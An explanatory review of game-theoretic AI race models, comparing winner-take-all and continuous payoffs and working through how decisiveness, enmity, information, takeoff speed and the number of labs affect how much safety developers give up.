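# Winner-take-all and continuous payoffs in models of the AI race

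## What does a race model assume, and where does takeoff speed come in?

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which several AI developers, usually companies or states, each decide how fast to move and how much care to take. Economists, political scientists and philosophers use these games to study how competition affects safety, and in particular how much corner-cutting it produces, meaning safety work or caution that a developer gives up to move faster. The modeller has to specify what the racers stand to gain. Some modellers offer a single prize, which goes entirely to whoever first reaches a certain level of AI. Others give every racer an income, or a share of some total, that rises as its position improves. The choice often depends on the modeller's guess about how quickly AI will improve once it reaches human level. But "winner-take-all", the usual name for the single prize, covers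 several assumptions, some of which can hold without the others.

### Where the models come from

Most of the methods used in AI race models are older than the worry about AI. Around 1980, economists began to model patent races, in which firms spend money on research and the first to make an invention gets the patent. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) trace this literature from early models in which each firm makes one investment decision to later ones in which firms watch each other's progress, overtake, and sometimes become discouraged when they fall behind. Contest theory developed alongside this work. The economist Gordon Tullock asked how much people will spend to win something that only one of them can have, such as a government licence, when spending more improves their odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

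In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) borrow the idea of a qualitative arms race from international relations research. In such a race, states compete to get a new kind of weapon rather than more of an old one.

In a patent race, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. AI modellers add the possibility of a disaster, either an accident or a loss of control, that destroys every racer's payoff, including the winner's. They assume it becomes more likely as the racers cut more corners. Emery and colleagues offer the Manhattan Project as a precedent. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and they say he privately urged the US government to delay while the physicists did more calculations. They argue that the work went ahead partly because the government did not know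 how far Germany had got.

These models derive the consequences of a set of assumptions and do not forecast. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) puts specific numbers of months and percentages into a race between three labs, but warns that they describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of the risk of catastrophe. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is a forecasting model, built to predict when AI will reach particular milestones.

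### Two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Lab A has a capability of 0.7 on some scale and Lab B has 0.5. Each lab picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a lab down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the lab with the higher score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster.

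Now the payoffs. A lab gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If the rival's AI works, the lab gets 1 minus its enmity, a number for how much worse it rates a rival's safe victory than its own. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Say enmity is 0.5. (The rules come from *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013); the numbers are only an illustration.)

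If both labs choose a safety level of 0.9, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.4, so A wins and B's expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If B lowers its safety level to 0.65, its score rises to −0.15 and it wins with an expected payoff of 0.65, but the chance of a disaster rises from 10 to 35 percent. Lab A's expected payoff is then only 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. If A lowers its own safety level to 0.8, it retakes the lead and its expected payoff rises to 0.8, which gives B a reason to cut again.

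The modeller looks for the point where this stops, called an equilibrium. It is a set of choices from which no racer gains by changing its own choice alone. If both labs choose 0.9, they are not at an equilibrium, because B gains by cutting. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody, and it doesn't require the labs to agree on anything. Armstrong and colleagues suggest picturing labs that reach it by gradually reducing their precautions in response to each other, though in the game itself each lab chooses only once. The equilibrium also depends on what the labs know, since a lab that can see its rival's capability may choose differently from one that has to guess.

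Other modellers specify the same parts differently. In Gan's model, labs choose what share of their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) to devote to making AI more capable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms decide only when to stop advancing, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Both models run over time, so they represent the danger as a hazard, the rate per month or year at which a disaster occurs given that none has occurred yet. Gan's example is a hazard of 1 percent a month, which gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year.

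Models also differ in which labs' behaviour affects the risk. In the two-lab game, only the winner's safety level matters. Emery and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too, and in Gan's model every lab's research adds to a shared risk. Fudenberg and Koh make the risk depend only on the most advanced firm.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

In the two-lab game the higher score wins for certain, however small the lead. Contest theorists usually prefer a rule that gives the lower scorer some chance. Such a rule is called a contest success function, a formula that turns the racers' positions or efforts into chances of winning. In Tullock's simplest version, each lab's chance equals its share of the total effort, so a lab that supplies two thirds of the effort has a two-thirds chance of winning. Gan and Emery and colleagues use a version that depends on the gap between the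 racers, in which each unit of lead multiplies the leader's odds by the same factor. If a lead of one unit makes the leader a 2-to-1 favourite, a lead of two units makes it a 4-to-1 favourite, however advanced the two labs are.

The size of that factor depends on decisiveness, which Emery and colleagues write as *m* and Gan writes as *κ* (kappa). When decisiveness is zero, position doesn't matter and a pure lottery decides who gets the prize. As decisiveness grows without limit, even the slightest lead becomes certain to win, as in the two-lab game.

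The same formula can set each lab's chance of winning the whole prize, as in Gan, or each firm's share of the income, as in Fudenberg and Koh's main example. A lab that cares only about its average payoff values a 60 percent chance of the whole prize the same as a guaranteed 60 percent of it. So a model with one indivisible prize can create much the same incentives as a model of market shares, provided a small lead changes the odds only a little.

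### Takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability in AI research to far beyond it. It is fast if it lasts days to months and gradual if it lasts years or decades. These cut-offs match those of Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who wrote about takeoff for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, but other writers use different ones. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years and "slow" for decades or centuries.

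Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that he calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. They add that the definitions can give different results, because AI might improve very quickly inside a laboratory before anyone outside makes much use of it. Recent writers mostly define takeoff by AI capability. Gan measures the time from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

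The case for a fast takeoff is that improvements to an AI could speed up further improvements. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, Bostrom models the speed of progress as the effort put into improving an AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the AI does most of the work on its own successor, effort grows with every improvement, and if difficulty grows more slowly, progress keeps accelerating. Sceptics reply that the difficulty will grow. Sarma and colleagues describe some who think a decade or more could pass between AI that fully automates research and AI that far exceeds people, because the need for more hardware, data or new theory would slow progress.

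Takeoff speed matters to race models because it affects how much a lead is worth. In a fast takeoff, a lab or state that is a few months ahead might complete the takeoff before its nearest rival begins. It could then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals completely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China, arguing that superintelligence could arrive so quickly that one state gains a decisive advantage, and that at most one party could win.

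In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in any sense that changed the balance of power, and that a country two years behind in AI would just have slightly worse AI. He argues that AI is a race only if it improves itself without limit past some threshold, because whoever reached that threshold first would then beat everyone else.

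In the simplest version of the usual view, a fast takeoff means a single prize for reaching a threshold, and a gradual takeoff means continuing competition with rewards in proportion to position. Whether this pairing holds is disputed.

### Three assumptions in one word

A modeller who assumes a winner-take-all race usually settles three questions at once: how surely a small lead wins (decisiveness), how much the loser forfeits, and whether the race has a finish line. As for what the loser forfeits, the two-lab game is strictly winner-take-all only when enmity is 1, because at any lower enmity a lab still gets something out of a rival's safe success. In Gan's model, every lab that survives keeps a stake of its own whether or not it wins the prize. A finish line is a threshold or date at which the race ends and the prize is settled for good. Without one, racers receive a flow payoff, which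 is income at every moment while the competition goes on, and a lab that is behind can later take the lead.

In a patent race, the first firm to finish gets the patent, whether it wins by a day or a year, and the runner-up may get nothing for its research. Yet spending need not be decisive, because luck has a lot to do with who finishes first. A firm that spends ten percent more than its rival may be only a slight favourite.

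A race for market share can also have a finish line. For example, a government might split a ten-year contract between two suppliers in proportion to their quality scores. The decision is final for ten years, but a slightly better score earns only a slightly larger share, and the weaker supplier still gets paid.

A rivalry can be winner-take-all at any given time and still have no end. For example, two neighbouring states might compete over the strait between them. The state with the stronger navy, even by a small margin, controls the strait and the other gets nothing from it, but the weaker state can later build more ships and take the strait back.

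Modellers also mix these assumptions. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies play a game taken from earlier work by Domingos and Han. Each company chooses a safe or an unsafe move in every round, and unsafe moves bring 50% more progress than safe ones. After a number of rounds that the players don't know in advance, the company with more progress wins a prize of 100. The winner then risks losing everything, and this risk grows with its unsafe moves. The other company gets no prize but keeps what it earned along the way.

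| Model | What a small lead does | What the racer behind gets | When the race ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Wins for certain | 1 minus enmity, if the winner's AI works | When the first AI is built |
| Emery and colleagues | Raises the chance of winning, by more when decisiveness is high | 1 minus enmity, if the winner's AI works | When the first AI is built |
| Gan | Raises the chance of the prize, by more when decisiveness is high | Its own stake without the prize, if no catastrophe occurs | When takeoff is over |
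| Fudenberg and Koh | Brings a somewhat larger income | A smaller income, until a disaster | Never, though firms can stop advancing |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Wins for certain | What it earned during the rounds | After a hidden number of rounds |

The table has no column for takeoff speed because most of these models contain no takeoff. Armstrong and colleagues' game does not model time. They assume that the first AI will be very powerful, which is easier to accept if one expects a fast takeoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance at a constant speed, and no point along the way represents human-level AI.

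The takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months when the labs go at full speed, which is somewhere between fast and gradual. The length of the takeoff, decisiveness and the size of the prize are separate parameters, so Gan can shorten the takeoff without changing the other two.

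## What happens when the first past a threshold takes everything?

The two labs in the earlier example stop undercutting each other when Lab A's safety level has dropped to 0.4 and Lab B's to 0.2. Lab A still wins, but its AI now has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster, up from 10 percent at the start. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the safety levels at which any pair of labs would stop. Their paper came out as a technical report in 2013 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016, and researchers still compare results from newer race models with it.

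### Where two labs stop cutting

In the version of the game where both labs can see each other's capability, the answer depends on the gap between their capabilities, D, and on enmity, e. Suppose the leader has picked a safety level s, and the laggard is deciding whether to overtake.

If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard then gets 1 − e, so the laggard's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

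To win, the laggard has to make up the gap by giving up precautions, choosing a safety level just under s − D. It then wins for certain, and its expected payoff is just under s − D, because that is the chance that its AI works.

Overtaking is the better choice whenever s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. A leader whose safety level is above D/e therefore loses the race. Below D/e, the leader is sure to win and its expected payoff equals its safety level, so it does best by raising that level to D/e. If D/e exceeds 1, the lead is big enough that the leader can take every precaution and still win, so its safety level is 1.

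Suppose the gap is 0.3. At enmity 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. To draw level, the laggard would have to drop all its precautions, and its AI would then be certain to fail. At enmity 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40 percent. The laggard gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by staying behind and can't get more by overtaking. If the leader tried 0.8 instead, the laggard would get 0.4 by staying behind and almost 0.5 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

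D/e is also the best case. Only the winner's precautions matter in this game, so a laggard that expects to lose is no worse off if it drops its precautions. If it does, the leader has to reduce its precautions too to stay ahead.

When the labs are exactly equal, D is 0 and so is the safety level, at any enmity above zero. If both labs choose the same safety level, each has a 50% chance of winning, and either can make its win certain by cutting precautions slightly. Such a cut adds almost no risk of disaster, so one lab always makes it, until no precautions are left. Both labs then get 0, because a disaster is certain. If both had taken full precautions, each could have expected 1 − e/2, which is 0.995 at an enmity of 0.01.

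Suppose the leader in the earlier example, with a gap of 0.3 and enmity at 1, commits to a safety level of 1 whatever happens. The laggard then overtakes by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 percent to about 30 percent, which benefits everybody outside the race. But the leader's expected payoff falls from 0.3 to 0, because it loses the race and, at enmity 1, a rival's success is worth nothing to it.

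### What the labs know about each other

Labs don't usually know exactly how far ahead or behind they are, so Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for labs that know only their own capability (private information) and for labs that don't know anybody's, including their own (no information). They think the no-information case is close to the real one, because AI developers know what money and people they have, but not how hard the problem is or which approach will work.

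In the model, any number of labs, n, can take part, and each has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ (mu). Giving up all precautions adds one point to a lab's score, so μ is the ratio of the most that skill can add to the most that corner-cutting can add. Skill mostly decides who wins if μ is 4, but it hardly matters if μ is close to 0, and then the only equilibrium is for every lab to take no precautions.

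In the no-information case, suppose two labs both have a safety level of 0.8, with μ and enmity both at 1. If one lab cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning goes up by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. Its AI is also 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, but this only matters in the half of cases where the lab would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the lab makes the cut. At a safety level of 0.5 the gain and the loss are equal, and the labs stop cutting. In general, n labs stop at μ/(en), or at 1 if that is smaller. Adding labs lowers the safety level because each lab is less likely to win, and so has less reason to make its own AI safe.

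With private information, a lab of capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak labs cut safety the most because they would rarely have won by being careful, so they have little to lose. With two labs (n = 2) and enmity at 1 (e = 1), a lab with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and a lab with capability 0.2 chooses 0.1.

With public information, the D/e rule applies to the best two labs and the others are irrelevant. Adding labs still makes things worse, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of μ with two labs and a sixth with five.

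Here is the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity at 0.5:

| How much skill can matter (μ) | Labs | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The danger falls as skill matters more, and it rises with enmity. (At enmity 1, the first row would be 50, 67 and 67 percent.) It usually rises with the number of labs too, except that when information is private and skill matters a lot, five labs are slightly safer than two. Only weak labs take big risks in that case, and the strongest of five labs is less likely to be weak than the strongest of two.

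The authors were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. The race is always safest when labs have no information. Labs that know where they stand can tell when cutting corners is to their advantage, so they do it more. Whether private or public information is worse depends on the model's parameters. When skill matters a lot, public information is worse, because two strong labs that happen to be close in skill are enough to create a high risk. With private information, a high risk requires every lab to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows.

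Based on this, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could build trust, share technology or merge their projects, and that funders could steer research towards approaches where skipping precautions doesn't help much. They also suggest that developers might keep their capabilities secret when enmity is high or skill matters a lot, though they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

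### Which results need a hairline lead to win

All of these numbers depend on the rule that even the smallest lead guarantees a win, and some of the results would not hold without it.

The clearest example is the collapse to zero safety between equal labs, which happens because an arbitrarily small cut in safety turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. If a small cut improved a lab's odds only slightly, the lab would weigh a small gain against a small added risk and could stop well short of zero. The D/e rule has the same weakness, because its derivation assumes the laggard knows exactly how much caution it has to give up and that giving up that much will be enough.

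The risk ranking of private and public information also changes. Labs that learn each other's capabilities may relax if they are far apart, or cut safety sharply if they are close. The danger in a close race depends on how much a narrow lead is worth. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager wrote after their 2022 draft on information hazards, public information is less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. To use Armstrong and colleagues' paper as an argument for secrecy, one must therefore first argue that tiny leads will be decisive, which is a claim about AI rather than game theory.

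The result about enmity looks much more robust. A lab gains se by winning instead of losing, where s is the winner's safety level and e is enmity, so lower enmity reduces that gain however the winner is chosen. The no-information case also depends little on the rule that the slightest lead wins everything. When labs don't know anyone's capability, each small cut in safety makes winning only a little more likely from their point of view.

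### More firms with the same resources

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a lab's capability does not depend on its spending. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes what the paper calls doom.

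They then ask what happens if more firms share the same total resources, such as chips and engineers. They find that a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

Competition gives firms an additional reason to move resources from safety to speed. A firm with no rivals gains only by getting AGI sooner, while a firm with rivals also takes some of their chance of being first. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this second benefit, because any increase in one firm's odds lowers its rivals' odds, but every firm pursues it anyway. Dziuda writes in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy that the race gets riskier "as the firms try to outpace one another."

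As the number of firms grows and AGI becomes more dangerous, building it becomes less attractive even to the firm that builds it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that gets there, but the firms still race.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm values being first to a working AGI at 1, a rival's success at 0, and doom at −4. Reaching AGI is then worth it only if the chance of doom is below 20 percent, because at 20 percent the expected gain (0.8 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × 4). If two firms would produce a 10 percent chance of doom and five firms a 30 percent chance, reaching AGI stops being worth it somewhere between two and five firms. With five firms, it is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 even to the winner, so each firm would prefer that nobody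 ever built it.

Giving each firm more money or computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. According to Dziuda, extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because the firms can spend more on safety as well as on speed. So a government that restricts chips might reduce the danger in a crowded industry and increase it in a concentrated one. The authors suggest that it would sometimes be better to limit the number of firms and then support those that remain.

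That advice depends heavily on the result about the number of firms, which other models contradict. Polborn, one of the three authors, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how much to restrain its own technology, and less restraint makes the technology stronger. Nobody knows in advance where the danger threshold is, and if even one player crosses it, everybody dies. If nobody does, the players compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a player's chances.

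In this model, catastrophe is most likely with two competitors, and adding more makes the players more careful, as long as each values winning less than it fears dying. In one of Polborn's examples, the prize is worth only a tenth as much as survival, but small advantages strongly affect who wins it. His formula gives a 42 percent chance of catastrophe with two players and 32 percent with five, even in the safest equilibrium. The more rivals a player has, the less likely a small extra risk is to put it ahead of them all, while its own death is just as bad however many others die with it.

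The two models differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which assumption reverses the result. The earlier model has no fixed pool of resources and no race to arrive first, since every player ends up with a technology to compete with. In both models, the danger is greater with two competitors than with a single developer. The same is true of Armstrong and colleagues' game, where a lab with no rival has no reason to cut safety. Whether a fifth or sixth lab increases the danger is much less settled.

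### Why staying out doesn't protect a firm

Dziuda argues that a firm might stay in the race even if reaching AGI has negative expected value, because quitting wouldn't protect it from a catastrophe caused by another firm. Firms therefore "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Suppose, using the invented numbers from before, that four rivals are racing and there is a 30 percent chance of doom. A firm that stays out expects 0.3 × −4 = −1.2. If it joins and joining doesn't change the danger, it still expects −1.2 from doom, but it also has a one-in-five chance of the prize if there is no doom, which adds 0.7 ÷ 5 = 0.14. Its total is −1.06, which is bad but better than staying out.

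Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this argument into a theorem. Two players each choose when to deploy AGI, and whoever comes second gets almost nothing. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out, leaving only the difference between winning and losing. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect a net loss from doing so the "suicide region".

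Surprisingly, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to when the players deploy in Tan's model, so a bigger catastrophe only adds to the situations in which they deploy at a loss. In the invented example, if doom were worth −40 instead of −4, a firm would still join the race, because it would expect −11.86 inside the race and −12 outside it.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that joining doesn't change the danger. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and a fifth firm raises the chance of doom from 30 to 32 percent. If doom is worth −4, the firm expects about −1.14 by joining and −1.2 by staying out, so it still joins. But if doom is worth −40, it expects about −12.7 by joining and −12 by staying out, so it should stay out. Even a small added risk then outweighs a one-in-five chance of the prize. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters unless the firm is confident that its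 own work adds no risk. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own model, additional firms make AGI more dangerous, which gives the firm reason to doubt that.

It isn't obvious how confident a real company could be about this. A small lab that is years behind probably adds little to the danger directly. A lab near the front may well speed up everybody else, which would greatly weaken the argument that the race would go on just the same without it.

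The argument is harder to avoid in Polborn's model, where the danger depends only on the most reckless player. A more careful player gets a weaker technology and no extra safety, so every player, including those who care least about winning, ends up as reckless as the one who most wants to win. Polborn mentions the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who wrote that accepting Nazi rule would be better than risking the end of humanity. A player like that, who wouldn't accept any extra risk for the sake of victory, could not make the outcome any safer by holding back.

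Both arguments take the rivals' behaviour as given. Tan describes a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which two players choose, before any race has started, whether to develop AGI safely or to race. If the loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first, it is stable for both to hold back. Each can see that the other is being careful, so its own racing would create a danger that isn't already there, and the loss no longer cancels out. Tan replies that his model covers players who are already racing and expect each other to continue. Both models can be right, because the prospect of a big enough catastrophe might keep a race from starting but not stop one already under way, if each player is sure the other won't stop.

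A lot therefore depends on whether a firm can change what its rivals expect. The Harris School article argues that a firm that convincingly commits to slower and safer development can get its competitors to slow down too, which may leave them all better off. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a leader's commitment also makes the laggard more careful, but the leader loses the race as a result. A commitment is more attractive when moving somewhat slower reduces a firm's chance of winning without eliminating it.

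Bueno de Mesquita thinks the same incentives could explain why the heads of some AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a company can want it for its own benefit as well as the public's. He and his colleagues also see some merit in a government AGI project that puts safety ahead of speed. They think it would offer a safer route to AGI and lead private firms to be more careful too.

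## What changes when a small lead no longer settles the race?

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, a lab that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Real developers can't count on that. A lab with more computing power may back the wrong method, and a poorer rival may hit on the right one by luck. The logistic contest success function, which Emery and colleagues use, adds this luck to the game. If lab 1 has score k₁ and lab 2 has score k₂, then

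P(lab 1 wins) = exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. If m is 0, both exponentials equal 1, so the race is a lottery. As m grows without bound, the higher score's exponential swamps the other one, which brings back the hairline win.

A lab that gives up every precaution adds one point to its score, so giving up a tenth of them adds 0.1. A lead of that size gives the lab a 60 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 4 and a 73 percent chance when it is 10.

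### Two equal labs again

This simplified version of the game is made up for illustration. Two labs have the same capability and choose safety levels s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. Lab 1 wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(m(s₁ − s₂))). The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level. The winner gets 1 if its AI works, and the loser gets nothing.

Suppose both labs have a safety level of 0.5 and decisiveness, m, is 10. If one lab cuts its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.025. When the labs are equally safe, the rise is about the size of the cut times m/4. A win is worth 0.5, so the lab gains 0.0125. Its AI is also 0.01 more likely to fail, but this matters only in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The cut therefore benefits the lab, and the other lab has the same incentive.

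The labs stop cutting precautions when the gain from a further small cut d, which is (m/4) × d × s, equals the loss, which is d/2. This happens when s = 2/m. If 2/m is more than 1, both labs take full precautions.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety level where equal labs stop | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
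| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |

Equal labs drop to zero safety in the hairline game, but here they do so only in the limit, as decisiveness grows without bound. Up to a decisiveness of 2, neither lab cuts any corners. As decisiveness rises further, each lab still wins half the time, but its expected payoff falls from 0.5 at a decisiveness of 2 to 0.1 at 10.

The example assumes full enmity, since the loser gets nothing even from a rival's safe AI. For equal labs with enmity e and decisiveness m, the equations in Emery and colleagues' proofs give a precaution level of 2/(m × e), capped at 1. At an enmity of 0.5, equal labs therefore take full precautions up to a decisiveness of 4. At a decisiveness of 10, their precaution level is 0.4, compared with 0.2 under full enmity.

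Uncertainty about capability affects safety choices much as luck does. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, two labs that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, choose the same safety level as two equal labs do when decisiveness is 4/μ, where μ is the most that skill can add to a score.

### A cliff or a slope

The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, written partly with Nuño Sempere, attributes the race to the bottom to a "cliff" in the payoffs. When the higher score always wins, a lab that barely overtakes its rival goes from certain defeat to certain victory. The author notes that this makes a tiny cut in safety worthwhile even for a lab that sees some value in its rival's success.

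Once the chance of winning changes smoothly, the lab has to compare two small quantities. The post's rule is that a lab should move resources from safety to speed only if

(relative fall in its chance of a safe AI) / (relative rise in its chance of winning) < (relative loss if its rival wins instead).

The stripped-down game gives the same answer under this rule. At a decisiveness of 10 and a safety level of 0.5, cutting safety by 0.01 lowers a lab's chance of a safe AI by 2 percent and raises its chance of winning by 5 percent. The ratio of the first change to the second is 0.4. This is below the relative loss, which is 1 at full enmity, so the lab cuts. At a safety level of 0.2, both changes are 5 percent, so the ratio is 1 and the lab stops cutting.

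The rule also covers labs that differ. Suppose a lab values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, and the rival's AI is three times as likely to be safe. The lab then does better by losing, so it should move resources towards safety. If a lab cares far more about avoiding disaster than about who wins, the right-hand side of the rule depends only on how much more dangerous the rival's AI would be. Such a lab has no reason to give up safety unless its rival is more reckless.

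In the post's example, a careful lab faces a reckless rival and doesn't mind who wins, so long as the AI is safe. As the careful lab moves resources into speed, its chance of winning rises linearly to one half and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. After a commenter corrected an algebra mistake in the post, the result is that the lab should start giving up safety if its present chance of winning is below 25 percent, however reckless the rival is. A lab with a 10 percent chance should therefore give up some safety to make the rival less likely to win, while a lab with a 30 percent chance should not.

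### When one lab is well ahead

Labs are seldom exactly equal. If one has more capability than the other, the stripped-down game gives these chances of disaster, with enmity still at 1 and both labs aware of the gap:

| Gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 8% | 15% | 18% | 0% |

When the labs are close, the danger generally rises as a lead becomes more decisive. With a gap of 1, the danger is below 20 percent in every column, and it disappears if the leader is certain to win, because the leader can then take every precaution without losing its place. Depending on the gap, a very decisive lead can therefore make the race safer than a moderately decisive one.

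Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find the same pattern in the full model, where states have random capabilities. They prove in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that if states know only their own capability, or no capabilities at all, the risk always rises with decisiveness unless the risk is zero. If capabilities are public, they prove only that the risk is higher when decisiveness is unlimited than when it is near zero. In their simulations of the public case, the risk climbs sharply and then falls slightly once decisiveness passes 20.

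### Does the laggard give up?

A player who falls far behind in a contest may give up, which contest theorists call the discouragement effect. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) studies tug-of-war contests, in which two players fight a series of battles until one is ahead by a set number of wins. Each win makes overall victory more likely for the player in front. The player behind concedes, the leader wins easily, and their total effort stays below a fixed share of the prize's value, however large a lead the rules require.

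In the race game, a lab that falls behind does not give up as a tug-of-war player does. A tug-of-war player spends effort whether it wins or loses, so a player with no hope of winning saves effort by stopping. In the race game, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a lab that expects to lose gains nothing by being careful. With a gap of 1 and a decisiveness of 10, the leader's safety level is 0.90 and the laggard's is 0.11. The race is fairly safe because the leader is careful, and more than half of the remaining danger comes from the 11 percent of races that the laggard wins.

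*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a game with this structure. Unsafe moves brought a higher immediate payoff and faster progress, but they raised the chance of a setback for a participant who won or tied. Participants who fell behind chose unsafe moves more often, which is reasonable under these rules because losers never suffer the setback. We can learn little from this about laggards who have to pay for racing even when they lose, as companies do when they buy chips.

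A laggard can have other reasons to hold back. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, a laggard that is moderately adversarial or not very capable doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The result is different when the rivals are highly adversarial, which fits the role of enmity in the race game. A state that sees some value in its rival's safe success has something to lose if its own conduct can spoil that success.

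In another model, the leader holds back while the laggard races. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), considers two states that can pause or race to build superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win. The model uses uncertainty, the inverse of decisiveness, and lets a catastrophe be worse than defeat. Suppose a win is worth 1, a defeat 0, and a catastrophe some negative amount. The formulas imply that, at a decisiveness of 10, a mutual pause between equal states is stable if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a win is good. At a decisiveness of 5, the figure drops to about 0.8. So when a lead is less certain to win, states need less fear of catastrophe to stay paused.

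When one state leads by 0.2 and decisiveness is back at 10, the laggard races if a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a win is good. The leader pauses even though it expects this. The laggard would probably lose if both paused, so it gives up little by risking a race. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". Their pause is mild, though. It lowers a state's score by 0.15 relative to racing and leaves it able to win, whereas a state that really stopped would fall further behind every month.

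The discouragement effect may also not hold in every contest. In standard lottery contests, any extra effort by the leader makes the laggard's effort less effective. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this suppression and study contests in which the leader's effort can also make the laggard's more effective. They conclude that several familiar results of contest theory depend on suppression. The logistic formula has it too, because each extra point adds less to the laggard's chance as the leader pulls away. A lab that publishes its methods, or sells access to a model that helps with research, may instead make its rivals' effort more effective. Its lead would then discourage them less than the formula implies.

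### When the loser's mistakes count too

A wide gap makes the race safer in these games partly because they assume that the loser's recklessness harms nobody. Emery and colleagues drop that assumption. They define the overall safety of the race as a weighted average of the two labs' safety levels, with weight γ (gamma) on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's. Only the winner's safety counts at γ = 1, and both labs' safety counts equally at γ = 0.5.

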